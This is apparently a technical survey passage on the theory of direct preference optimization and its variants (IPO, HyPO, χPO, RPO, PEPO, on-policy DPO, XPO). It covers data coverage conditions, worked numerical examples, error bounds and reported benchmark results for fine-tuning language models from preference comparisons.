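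The form log(t_ref² + t²) connects DPO to robust estimation, where such penalties limit the influence of noisy observations. A given fall in t² lowers the loss more when t_ref² is small, meaning the reference policy already ranks the pair correctly. If the reference gives the better response 0.9 and the worse one 0.1, then at β = 1 lowering t² by 0.05 from its starting value reduces the loss by 0.25. With the two probabilities swapped, the same change reduces it by 0.003. Under a constraint that limits the total change in t², DPO would therefore lower t² mainly on pairs the reference already ranks correctly, where improvement is least needed. It is unclear whether real constraints act on t² in this way, because a training step changes log-probabilities more directly than it changes ratios.

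The 2024 paper also proposes a loss, called TYPO, whose derivation never inverts an optimal policy:

E[log(1 + π(y_l | x)/π(y_w | x))] + λ · KL(π_ref ‖ π), with λ > 0.

The first term fits the policy's own odds to the raters' preferences, and the second keeps the policy near the reference. Hu and colleagues argue that constraints cannot undermine this derivation, because they never claimed that it matches RLHF. With a restricted policy class, however, minimizing the loss still requires a compromise between comparisons. When the reference policy is uniform, the first term is the DPO loss at β = 1. In the three-response example with ten times as many labels on pair 1–3 as on each other pair, TYPO with a small λ therefore ends near θ = 0.40, as DPO does. The expected reward there is 0.90, compared with 1.00 for the reference policy.

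## What the comparison data must cover

Comparisons constrain only the responses that appear in them, so a preference loss can leave much of the policy undetermined even if the policy class contains π* and training finds a global minimum. The rest depends on where training starts, how the network generalizes and what penalties the developer adds.

### A response that no rater saw

Azar and colleagues give the simplest case in an appendix, with a reference policy that is uniform over three responses. The data policy μ assigns probability 1/2 to each of y₁ and y₂ and 0 to y₃. Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer y₁ to y₂. At β = 1, the IPO loss reaches its minimum whenever π(y₁)/π(y₂) = e^0.3 ≈ 1.35. The probability of y₃ does not appear in the loss, so it can take any value below 1, and infinitely many policies minimize the loss.

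DPO's loss also depends only on π(y₁)/π(y₂). In this example, the loss is at its minimum when that ratio is 4, so y₁ gets 80 percent of whatever probability is not assigned to y₃.

These minimizers can differ greatly in quality. Suppose that, of the three summaries, raters compare only the vague y₁ and the wordy y₂. At β = 1, every policy of the form (a, a, 1 − 2a) then minimizes the DPO loss. The policy with a = 0.25 is π*, which has J = 0.69. If a policy never produces the short, accurate y₃, or almost always does, its J is close to 0, well below the reference policy's 0.52.

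Training converges to one of these minimizers. If each response has its own logit, the DPO gradient lowers the logit of y₁, raises that of y₂ by the same amount and leaves that of y₃ unchanged. Starting from the reference policy, training ends at (0.37, 0.37, 0.26), where J is 0.57. The unseen response, y₃, keeps roughly its reference probability. This is a sensible default, but it comes from the starting point, since the loss does not depend on the probability of y₃.

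Azar and colleagues report a worse outcome in an experiment with an unobserved response y_c. The policy trained with DPO did not depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of β, while under IPO the probability of y_c changed gradually with β. The dataset printed in the paper can't explain this. Its two comparisons are both between y_a and y_b, and each response wins once, so both losses are lowest when y_a and y_b are equally likely. Neither loss moves the logit of y_c. A policy that starts uniform should therefore stay close to uniform under both losses, so the experiment probably used a different dataset.

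In a network, responses share parameters, so training on the responses in the data also changes the probabilities of the others, which can help. Song and colleagues give an example with a uniform reference policy and a log-linear class, in which responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If the reward weights are 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make y₃ the worst response and contradict its conclusion.) Comparisons between y₁ and y₂ alone determine the difference between the two weights, which determines the whole policy. At β = 10 the policy is (0.20, 0.31, 0.49). DPO therefore lowers the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ and raises that of y₃, the best response, even though no rater saw y₃.

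For such a class, coverage depends on the features of the responses. A standard measure is the average of φ(y)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(y) over the policy's responses, where Σ is the average of φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ under μ. If μ produces only y₁ and y₂, equally often, this measure is 2 for a policy that produces only those two responses. It is 10 for a policy that always produces y₃, even though the ratio π(y₃)/μ(y₃) is infinite.

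Song and colleagues also simulated 100 responses with 16 features each, using 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell. A drop in the probability of preferred responses therefore does not by itself mean that training has failed.

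The extrapolation depends on the assumption that the reward is linear in the features. If the true reward of y₃ in the three-response example were 0, the comparisons and the trained policy would be the same, but the policy's expected reward would fall from 2.17 to 1.91.

### How much coverage DPO, IPO and RLHF need

Since a language model can in principle produce any response, Song and colleagues bound probability ratios instead of requiring full support. They take the reference policy as the data policy and compare two conditions. One is all-policy coverage. The other, which they call local KL-ball coverage, requires

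π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_K for every policy with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K.

Their counterexample shows why DPO needs the stronger condition. The reference policy generates y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. Suppose DPO's implied rewards, with the log Z term of π* included, are too low by 0.01 on both y₁ and y₂. The fit is excellent, with a mean squared error of 0.0001. But at β = 0.1, this error multiplies the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ by e^(−0.1), or 0.905. The remaining 9.5 percent has to go to y₃, and because the reference policy never generates y₃, the KL divergence is infinite and J = −∞.

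IPO can fail in the same way even with an exact minimizer of its population loss. If the reference policy generates y₁ and y₂ with probability ½ each, the loss again fixes only their ratio, so a minimizer can give y₃ positive probability, which makes J = −∞. (The proof gives the log-ratio gap as p/β where it should be (p − ½)/β, but this does not affect the conclusion.) The uniqueness theorem of Azar and colleagues still holds because it applies only to policies with the same support as the reference policy.

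For a language model, these infinite losses become finite. If π_ref(y₃) is 10⁻⁴⁷, about what a uniform policy gives a ten-token response, then at β = 0.1 the policy's 9.5 percent probability on y₃ adds about 1 to the KL penalty, which is still a severe loss if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A second construction by Song and colleagues needs no zero probabilities. Suppose the reference policy writes some response once in 10,000 times, and DPO's implied reward for it is too high by 10. The mean squared error is only 0.01, but at β = 0.1 the policy writes this response almost every time.

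Two-stage RLHF rules out such errors if the reward model's outputs are bounded, and developers commonly clip or normalize them. If the outputs lie between −R′ and R′, the optimal policy for the fitted reward satisfies KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β. Song and colleagues use this to prove

J(π*) − J(π_RLHF) ≤ O(C_K √ε), with K = 2R′/β,

where ε is the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy. Their guarantee for DPO has the same form, with the all-policy constant in place of C_K.

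C_K is never larger than the all-policy constant, but it may not be much smaller. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, K is 20. A tabular policy can stay within this budget and still put 19 percent of its probability on a response whose reference probability is 10⁻⁴⁷. C_K is then about 2 × 10⁴⁶, hardly better than the all-policy constant of 10⁴⁷. The closed form of the RLHF optimum gives a far better constant, because the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) equals exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z. This ratio is at most e^(2R′/β), which is about 5 × 10⁸ at β = 0.1 and 7.4 at β = 1. RLHF therefore has a useful guarantee when β is large, but at β = 0.1 the bound excludes nothing unless the reward model's error is implausibly small.

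Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty, because a policy can have a modest KL divergence from the reference policy and still make some responses far more likely than the reference policy does.

### HyPO

The advantage of RLHF in these theorems comes from the bound on the reward, and DPO can have it too. If a developer could discard every policy with a KL divergence above 2R′/β before minimizing the DPO loss, the guarantee with C_K would hold for DPO as well. Song and colleagues turn this constraint into a penalty and call the result hybrid preference optimization (HyPO):

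L_HyPO(π) = L_DPO(π) + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

DPO is derived from a KL penalty, but its loss applies that penalty only through the responses in the dataset. HyPO estimates the KL divergence on responses that the current policy generates. Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of comparisons, then samples two responses per prompt from the policy and lowers the probability of those that are now much more likely under the policy than under the reference policy. The sampled responses need no labels or reward model.

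In the three-summary example where no rater saw y₃, a very small λ would give the minimizer of the DPO loss that is closest to the reference policy. This is (0.37, 0.37, 0.26), the same policy that training with free logits found. A large λ also pulls the policy away from π* on responses that the data cover well, because it adds a second penalty to the one in DPO.

The summarization results used Pythia models and the same Reddit posts as the tests of REBEL, with GPT-4 as the judge:

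| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO improved the summaries while staying closer to the reference policy. HyPO and DPO both used β = 0.05, so the results don't show whether DPO would have done as well with a larger β. HyPO's win rates are also lower than PPO's in the REBEL tests. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better, a possibility their coverage theory does not address.

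For chat, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate was 26.0 percent before training, 28.4 after DPO and 30.7 after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, the model's score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 after DPO but was 8.09 after HyPO. However, HyPO had an extra penalty on length in this experiment, so the KL term may not account for all of the difference. HyPO also took 18 hours to train, compared with 3 for DPO, because it requires sampling.

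### Two replies to the counterexamples

Gopalan and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether DPO can output the policy in the counterexample. The construction proves that a policy with a nearly perfect fit can be terrible, but a training run that starts at the reference policy may never reach that policy, as the calculation with free logits illustrates. A lower bound for DPO therefore needs an example in which the minimizer itself is bad.

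Their other reply is that all-policy coverage is not enough. In their three-response example with a single weight, the reference policy is uniform, so C = 3 covers every possible policy, yet DPO can lower the expected reward. This does not contradict the guarantee of Song and colleagues, which assumes that the implied reward is accurate. When nearly all labels in the example are on responses 1 and 3, DPO's implied reward has a mean squared error ε of 2, even after the best constant shift. The policy class forces this error on the fit, so good coverage cannot remove it. C√ε is then about 4.2, more than the whole range of the rewards, so the bound is true but uninformative.

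### Deriving χPO

Huang and colleagues need only single-policy coverage because they change the penalty. Their method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. With z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) and y drawn from the reference policy, the chi-squared divergence is ½ E[(z − 1)²]. It therefore grows with the square of the ratio, whereas the KL divergence grows roughly with its logarithm.

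For a single prompt, the new objective is

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π_ref(y) f(z), where f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z.

The first part of f gives the chi-squared divergence and the second gives the KL divergence. To find the maximum over all policies, differentiate with respect to π(y), with a multiplier c for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Since f′(z) = (z − 1) + (log z + 1) = z + log z, the result is

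r(y) = β(z + log z) + c.

The constant c is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula just as β log Z does in DPO. The loss is therefore the DPO loss with log z replaced by z + log z:

L_χPO(π) = −E[log σ(β(z_w + log z_w) − β(z_l + log z_l))].

The version with a guarantee also clips the argument of σ to the range [−2R, 2R], where R is the maximum reward.

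The derivation needs the KL term even though the guarantee relies on the chi-squared term. With the chi-squared penalty alone, the optimal policy can assign a poor response zero probability, and the equation for r(y) then fails at that response. The logarithm in the KL term prevents this because it goes to minus infinity as z goes to zero. Any positive weight on the KL term up to 1 gives the same guarantee.

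To see what the change does, compare a response whose probability has changed with one whose probability has stayed the same. The table gives the difference in reward that each loss reads into the change at β = 0.1:

| Change in probability | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 100 times | 0.46 | 10.4 |
| Grows 10 times | 0.23 | 1.13 |
| Shrinks 10 times | −0.23 | −0.32 |
| Shrinks 100 times | −0.46 | −0.56 |

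When a response becomes a hundred times as likely, log z = 4.6 and z + log z = 104.6. For an unchanged response these values are 0 and 1, so the differences are 4.6β and 103.6β. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.46 in the learned reward is enough to make a response a hundred times as likely under DPO, while χPO requires an error of 10.4. If rewards differ by at most 1, the optimal policy can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely relative to an unchanged one under DPO, and fewer than 9 times under χPO. Both losses treat shrinking probabilities in nearly the same way.

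These ratios are for whole responses, so the penalty is severe for long texts. If every token of a 500-token response becomes 0.93 percent more likely, the whole response becomes about a hundred times as likely. A value of β that suits short summaries may therefore keep the policy almost unchanged on long answers.

### The guarantee for χPO

Let C again be the averaged single-policy coverage of a comparison policy π_c. Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, χPO's shortfall in expected reward against π_c is at most

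ε√C + βC + ε²/β, where ε = V · e^(2R) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n).

ε measures the error of the learned reward differences on pairs from the reference policy. The second term is the price of the penalty, which holds the policy back from imitating π_c. The third is the damage from errors in the learned reward. Setting β = ε/√C balances the last two terms and gives the bound of order ε√C quoted in the first section. That requires knowing C. A developer who doesn't know it can set β = ε, and the bound becomes εC. For C = 100, this is ten times worse.

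The proof shows why the chi-squared penalty is large enough to limit the effect of reward errors. When the learned reward is accurate to within ε on the reference policy's responses, its error on another policy's responses is at most of order ε√(1 + D), where D is that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. The trained policy maximizes its own implied reward minus both βD and a KL term. After the chi-squared penalty, it can therefore gain at most about ε√D − βD from errors, which is no more than ε²/(4β) for any D. A KL penalty alone gives no such bound because D can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence.

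The result rests on five assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and R.
- Both responses in every pair are independent draws from the reference policy.
- The policy class contains the optimal policy for the mixed penalty. This is realizability for χPO's own objective, so a class that contains DPO's π* need not satisfy it.
- For every policy in the class and every pair of responses, the implied rewards differ by at most V.
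- The class is finite, though standard arguments extend the result to infinite classes.

The bound on implied rewards limits every policy's ratio π/π_ref to about V/β, which seems to amount to all-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues argue that the bound excludes no useful policies, because the optimal policy's ratio never exceeds about 1 + R/β and policies with larger ratios could be discarded in advance. The same argument doesn't work for DPO, because its optimal policy can need ratios as large as e^(R/β).

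### An example in which DPO picks the wrong response

Huang and colleagues also give an example in which minimizing the DPO loss gives a bad policy. The reference policy produces one of four responses: a₀ with probability ½, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise. The true rewards are ½ for a₀, 1 for a₁ and 0 for the other two. The learner is given all this except which of a₁ and a₂ has reward 1, so each method chooses between two policies.

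With n = 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14 percent chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. If it does, DPO with β = 0.05 produces a policy that writes a₂, which has zero reward, 96 percent of the time. The expected reward of this policy is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. With the same wrong reward function and the same β, χPO produces a policy that writes a₂ only 0.5 percent of the time and a₀ otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.497.

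A larger β helps DPO, but its best result after the mistake is 0.47, at β ≈ 0.145. That is 0.03 below the 0.5 of a₀, still about ten times χPO's shortfall. The example is contrived, since a real policy class has more than two members, but it shows that DPO can output a bad policy.

Huang and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. They trained a Pythia model with 1 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline.

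| β | Passes over the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

In the first row, which uses the usual setting for DPO, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates long training and a small β. Part of this advantage comes from scale, because the same β restrains χPO's policy much more than DPO's. The evidence supports χPO as protection against a badly chosen β or too much training, but does little to show whether its best result beats DPO's.

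### Without Bradley–Terry

Single-policy coverage is not enough if preferences can be arbitrary and the aim is a minimax winner, a policy whose win rate against its strongest opponent is as high as possible. Huang and colleagues construct two sets of preferences, each with a minimax winner whose coverage constant is at most 2, and show that no method can do well on both, however many comparisons it has. Knowing that a policy has no strong opponent requires comparisons against every plausible opponent, including responses that the policy itself would never write. An iterative version of χPO has a guarantee if the data cover pairs of one response from the winner and one from any other policy. IPO instead aims for a high win rate against the data policy, so this impossibility result does not apply to it directly.

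### Adding a likelihood term

A simpler repair adds a term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for imitating good responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call this regularized preference optimization (RPO). Their example has three possible responses, a, b and c, but the data contain only one comparison, in which a beats b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has probability zero, however the policy divides the rest between a and c. Adding −log π(a) to the loss leaves one minimizer, the policy that always writes a. If each response had its own independent logit, training on the DPO loss alone would also lead to that policy, because it would raise a's logit without limit and leave c's unchanged. The extra term matters more in a network, where training on a and b can raise the probability of c.

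The theory behind RPO describes a game between a policy and an opponent who can choose any reward function in a given class. The opponent tries to give the policy a low score but is penalized if the chosen function fits the comparisons poorly. A policy that does well in this game can't rely on rewards that the data do not support. Liu and colleagues prove that its shortfall in expected reward is of order C²√(k/n), where C measures the coverage of the comparison policy and k the complexity of the reward class.

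In this game the policy moves first. The practical loss comes from letting the opponent move first, and Huang and colleagues find that the two orders are equivalent only if the reward class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of two of its reward functions. Neural reward classes generally aren't convex, and the practical loss can then fail. In the four-response example, the reference policy writes a₁ and a₂ equally often, so by symmetry a likelihood term on its responses doesn't favor either candidate policy. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt to this example and prove that, with a probability that does not vanish as n grows, the shortfall of the practical loss is at least of order 1/log n for every β and every weight on the likelihood term. χPO's shortfall is of order 1/√n. For a million comparisons, 1/log n is about 0.07 and 1/√n is 0.001.

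The term can still be useful in practice. Liu and colleagues report that RPO did better than DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 with two 7-billion-weight Zephyr models, and that it reduced the fall in the probability of preferred responses. But the theorem does not explain these results unless the network's reward class behaves as if it were convex.

### Distilling a reward model

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, fit a reward model and then train the policy so that differences in its implied reward match differences in the reward model's scores. The loss is a squared error, as in the first round of REBEL. Because the scores are finite, a unanimous label no longer pushes the policy to an extreme. Once the reward model exists, the loss needs no human labels, so a developer can apply it to responses that raters never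 compared.

Distillation shifts the coverage problem to the reward model, which may score unfamiliar responses wrongly. Fisch and colleagues therefore also use several reward models and train the policy to do well under the least favourable one. Huang and colleagues treat this method and RPO as variants of the same game, so the method's guarantee for neural classes has the same gap.

### When the data policy is unknown

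χPO assumes that the compared responses come from the reference policy, and RPO needs a known policy that the data cover well. Public datasets often satisfy neither condition. The responses in UltraFeedback, for example, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between policies instead. Its method, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO), splits the comparisons into L parts and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly more cautious DPO loss. To generate text, apart from a correction for each prompt, PEPO gives each response the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, then rescales these values.

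Suppose two policies give the three summaries the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Ignoring the correction, the lowest probabilities for each summary are (0.2, 0.3, 0.1), which rescale to (0.33, 0.50, 0.17). PEPO therefore gives the highest probability to the second summary, the only one on which the policies agree. It can sample from this distribution without computing the sum over all responses by drawing a response from one of the policies and accepting it with a probability equal to the response's lowest probability divided by the probability that policy gives it. In this example it accepts 60 percent of the draws, and it needs more draws when the policies disagree more.

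For a tabular policy, Barla and colleagues prove that the shortfall in J is at most of order

√(C · e^R · |X| · |Y|² / n),

where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of prompts and responses, and C is the averaged single-policy coverage under the unknown μ. The developer doesn't have to know C either. When β is large, there is a faster rate proportional to 1/(βn), with the largest ratio in place of the average.

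The theorem gives no useful guarantee for language because of its dependence on |Y|. With ten-token responses, there are 10⁴⁷ possible responses, so n would have to exceed 10⁹⁴. The theorem also requires L = 3.5 · log(|X||Y|²/δ) policies, which is 768 for a single prompt and δ = 0.05. The experiments used 2 or 3 policies, and most took the lowest probability across policies separately for each token, which the theorem does not cover.

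PEPO nevertheless performs well in experiments. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on UltraFeedback, PEPO's responses beat the initial model's in 76.1 percent of comparisons, compared with 70.7 percent for χPO and 69.7 percent for DPO with a likelihood term. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2, 82.8 and 72.4 percent. Each figure is for the number of passes over the data that worked best for that method. Some of PEPO's advantage may be unrelated to coverage, because it runs several policies whenever it generates text, and combining models often helps for other reasons. Since its output is not a single set of weights, PEPO suits only the last stage of training.

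Barla and colleagues list as an open question whether a DPO-style method can achieve single-policy coverage for general policy classes when μ is unknown. They also note that the guarantees for χPO and RPO still assume a policy class that contains the optimum over all policies.

### The guarantees side by side

In the table, n is the number of comparisons, ε is the mean squared error of the learned or implied reward on the data, and C is the constant for the coverage condition in the same row. The last column omits constant and logarithmic factors. Every guarantee except the last assumes Bradley–Terry preferences with bounded rewards.

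| Method | Objective | Preferences | Realizability | Coverage | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Reward minus KL penalty | Bradley–Terry | Implied reward accurate on the data | All-policy, μ = π_ref | C√ε |
| RLHF | Reward minus KL penalty | Bradley–Terry | Fitted reward bounded and accurate on the data; exact optimum over all policies | KL ball of size 2R′/β, μ = π_ref | C√ε |
| HyPO, with a hard limit on KL | Reward minus KL penalty | Bradley–Terry | Implied reward accurate on the data | KL ball of size 2R′/β, μ = π_ref | C√ε |
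| χPO, β tuned to C | Reward | Bradley–Terry | Class contains the optimum for the mixed penalty; implied rewards differ by at most V | Single-policy, μ = π_ref | V · e^(2R) · √(C log(\|Π\|)/n) |
| RPO | Reward | Bradley–Terry | Reward class contains the true reward and is convex | Single-policy, relative to a known policy that μ covers | C²√(k/n) |
| PEPO | Reward minus KL penalty | Bradley–Terry | Tabular class | Single-policy, μ unknown | √(C · e^R · \|X\| · \|Y\|²/n) |
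| Iterative χPO | Win rate against the strongest opponent | Any | Preference class contains the truth; policy class contains the optimum of every round | Pairs of the winner and any other policy, μ = π_ref | C/√n, given enough unlabelled pairs |

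## Drawing new pairs from the policy during training

A fixed dataset contains only responses that some earlier policy happened to write. If a labeller is available during training, a developer can collect new comparisons as the policy changes. On-policy DPO, also called online DPO, repeats three steps:

1. Sample some prompts and draw two independent responses to each from the current policy.
2. Have people or a judging model pick the better response in each pair.
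3. Minimize the DPO loss on the labelled pairs, still with π_ref as the reference policy, and make the result the current policy.

Sampling from the current policy relaxes the coverage assumption, because the data policy μ is updated during training. It also makes the two responses independent draws from one distribution, as the IPO derivation requires. In the first round, μ is still the reference policy, so its gaps in coverage remain. For DPO, the labelling step still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and it also assumes that the labeller's preferences are the ones the developer wants. The update step does not relax the realizability assumption, because the policy class is the same in every round.

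When realizability fails, fresh pairs can raise the expected reward, as in the class (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1) with rewards 1, 2 and 0 and a uniform reference policy. At β = 1 and with unlimited labels, one round of DPO gives θ = −0.43 and an expected reward of 1.17. Repeating the three steps leads to θ = −0.87 and a reward of 1.36, close to the RLHF optimum at θ = −1.0, which has a reward of 1.42. But with the earlier rewards of 12, 12 and 0, θ stays at 0 in every round, even with fresh pairs.

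### How coverage improves from round to round

Kim and colleagues analyse on-policy DPO for the log-linear class. Their measure of coverage is based on how much the features φ vary. Let V(π) be the covariance matrix of the features over a policy's responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts. The coverage of π* by π is the smallest C for which

V(π*) ≼ C · V(π).

This means that in every direction, the variance of the features under π* is at most C times their variance under π. C is at most the largest ratio π*/π and, like the earlier feature-based measure, can be much smaller.

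Besides Bradley–Terry preferences and an exact labeller, the analysis assumes:

- Realizability: the optimal weights θ* exist and lie within a distance W of the reference policy's weights, θ = 0.
- Under π*, the features vary in every direction, with a variance of at least λ.
- Coverage worsens regularly with distance. If C(t) is the worst coverage of π* by any policy whose weights are within t of θ*, then √C(t) is a convex function of t. Since C(t) is at most e^(2t), that bound can replace C(t) if necessary.

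If the current weights are within t of θ*, then n fresh comparisons bring them, with high probability, to within a distance t′ that satisfies

t′² ≤ c · C(t)/n,

where c depends on β, W, λ, the number of features and a logarithm of n. When n is large enough, t′ is smaller than t. The new policy then covers π* better, so the next batch of the same size leaves a smaller error. For rewards of moderate size (βW near 1), K rounds of n comparisons give a squared distance of at most order

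max(W²/n, W²η^(2K)).

η can be any number below 1, and n must exceed C(W) times a multiplier that grows as η shrinks. Each round therefore cuts the distance by a constant factor until sampling error dominates.

A method that learns only from the reference policy's responses can need on the order of C(W)/ε² comparisons to get within ε of θ*. On-policy DPO needs about max(W²/ε², C(W) · log(W/ε)) in total. With C(W) = 10,000, W = 5 and ε = 0.1, the counts are 1,000,000 and 39,000, ignoring constants. Kim and colleagues prove the first figure for a worst case, with a single prompt and a reference policy chosen to make the important responses rare, so the difference can be much smaller on other problems.

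The constants also restrict the one-round bound to very large batches. With ten features, βW = 1, the largest possible λ and a 5 percent chance of failure, the bound requires at least about 25 million comparisons per round, even if coverage is perfect. The theorem therefore explains why fresh pairs help, but it isn't a guide to choosing a batch size. A corollary is more useful for dividing the labels between rounds. If coverage worsens fast enough with distance, the best schedule has a large first batch, when coverage is poor, then smaller batches, and a large last batch for precision.

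Kim and colleagues also remove the dependence on coverage by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution, designed in advance so that its features vary in every direction. Two rounds are then enough. But computing that distribution requires optimizing over all responses to every prompt, which is impossible for text of realistic length.

### One round with numbers

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a common one and a better one whose reward is higher by 1. The reference policy generates the better response 1 percent of the time. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response by e⁵ ≈ 148 and generates it 60 percent of the time.

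A developer draws 2,000 pairs from the reference policy. Only about 40 contain both responses, and the rest give no information about the reward gap. On average, raters would prefer the good response in about 29 of the 40, but suppose that by chance they prefer it in only 26. The estimated gap is then ln(26/14) = 0.62 instead of 1, and DPO raises the probability of the good response to 0.18.

| | Reference policy | After one round |
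|---|---|---|
| Probability of the good response | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Ratio of π* to the policy on that response | 60 | 3.3 |
| Coverage constant of Kim and colleagues | 24 | 1.6 |
| Useful pairs among 2,000 new ones | 40 | 600 |
| Standard error of the reward gap from those pairs | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Although the first update was wrong by more than a third, it made the next batch of pairs fifteen times as informative. The developer would have to label about 30,000 pairs from the reference policy to get 600 useful ones.

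Small batches can break this process. With 200 pairs, about four contain both responses. If exactly four do, the labels all favor the good response 29 percent of the time, and the DPO loss then has no minimizer. Another 29 percent of the time, the good response wins at most two of the four comparisons, and its probability doesn't rise.

### Experiments with on-policy DPO

Kim and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using a larger reward model to label the pairs. On-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO on only the first round's pairs stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass over the data.

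They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for chat. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.0 percent before training and 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 percent after the three rounds of on-policy DPO. Three passes over a fixed set of pairs gave 41.3 percent. Both comparisons match the number of training steps but not the number of labels, since on-policy DPO gets new labels every round. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having more data rather than from sampling that data from the current policy.

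REBEL's rounds build on one another. Its win rate, by contrast, peaked at 43.8 percent in the third of five rounds and fell to 42.9 percent by the fifth. The win rate of a variant that subtracts the reward the policy has already absorbed rose to 44.1 percent in the fifth round. These differences are small but in the direction the theory predicts.

### When the policy never tries the good response

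On-policy DPO learns about a response only after the policy has sampled it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that sampling a good response can take exponentially long in 1/β. In their example, a good response has reward 1, a common one has reward ½, and the reference policy π_ref samples the good one with probability e^(−1/(8β)). The learner must choose between π_ref and π*.

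As long as both responses in every pair are the common one, the difference in implicit rewards is zero for any policy, so the DPO loss is the same for π_ref and π*, and the learner may keep the reference policy. With probability at least 1/e, the learner sees only such pairs for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds of one pair each, and J stays at least ⅛ below its maximum. That is 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. A network might improve sooner if training on other responses happened to raise the probability of the good one.

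Xie and colleagues fix this with exploratory preference optimization (XPO). In each round, XPO draws one response from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference policy. After t rounds, it minimizes the DPO loss summed over all pairs so far plus a bonus term:

Σᵢ −log σ(r̂(y_w,ᵢ) − r̂(y_l,ᵢ)) + α · Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ | xᵢ), with α > 0.

The second sum lowers the probability of responses typical of the reference policy, which leaves more for others. To see why this is a sensible way to explore, suppose that π is the optimal policy for some reward function r. The formula for π* then gives

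log π(ỹ) = log π_ref(ỹ) − (β log Z − r(ỹ))/β.

By line 2 of the DPO derivation, β log Z is the highest value of J under r. Making log π(ỹ) small therefore favours reward functions under which the best policy is much better than an ordinary response. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO picks an optimistic one. The policy gets a high reward if the optimism is justified; otherwise, the next labels correct it.

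In the example at β = 0.01, the log-probability of the common response is about 0 under the reference policy and −37.5 under π*. While the labels are uninformative, the bonus determines which of the two policies XPO chooses, so XPO tries the good response in the second round instead of after 134,000 rounds.

### Coverability and the guarantee for XPO

All-policy coverage asks how well one particular data policy covers the class. Coverability asks how well the best possible data policy could:

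C_cov(Π) is the largest ratio π(y | x)/μ(y | x) over all π in Π and all x and y, minimized over all distributions μ.

In the two-response example, the coverability C_cov is at most 2, because a μ that mixes the two policies equally covers both. With the reference policy as μ, the constant is about 270,000 at β = 0.01. For a single prompt, C_cov is the sum over responses of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each one. For every response y, the tabular class contains a policy that always writes y, so its coverability is the number of responses, or 10⁴⁷ for ten tokens. Limiting the policy class can help by lowering C_cov, as long as the class still contains π*.

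With probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy from T rounds of XPO satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ (V + R) · e^(2R) · √(C_cov(Π) · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

Rewards lie between 0 and R, and V bounds the size of every policy's implicit rewards. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, realizability and exact minimization of the objective in every round. It applies to nonlinear policy classes and doesn't require the reference policy to cover π*. Exact minimization is the hardest condition to meet, because the bonus makes the objective non-convex even for log-linear policies. Xie and colleagues expect the optimization to get harder as β shrinks, and exploration matters most when β is small.

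Their experiment is weak evidence for the bonus. After three rounds with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, XPO scored 29.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, while the model trained the same way without the bonus scored 27.3 and 24.9. They note that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds. The runs also differed from the algorithm, because both responses came from the current policy and α was zero in the last round.

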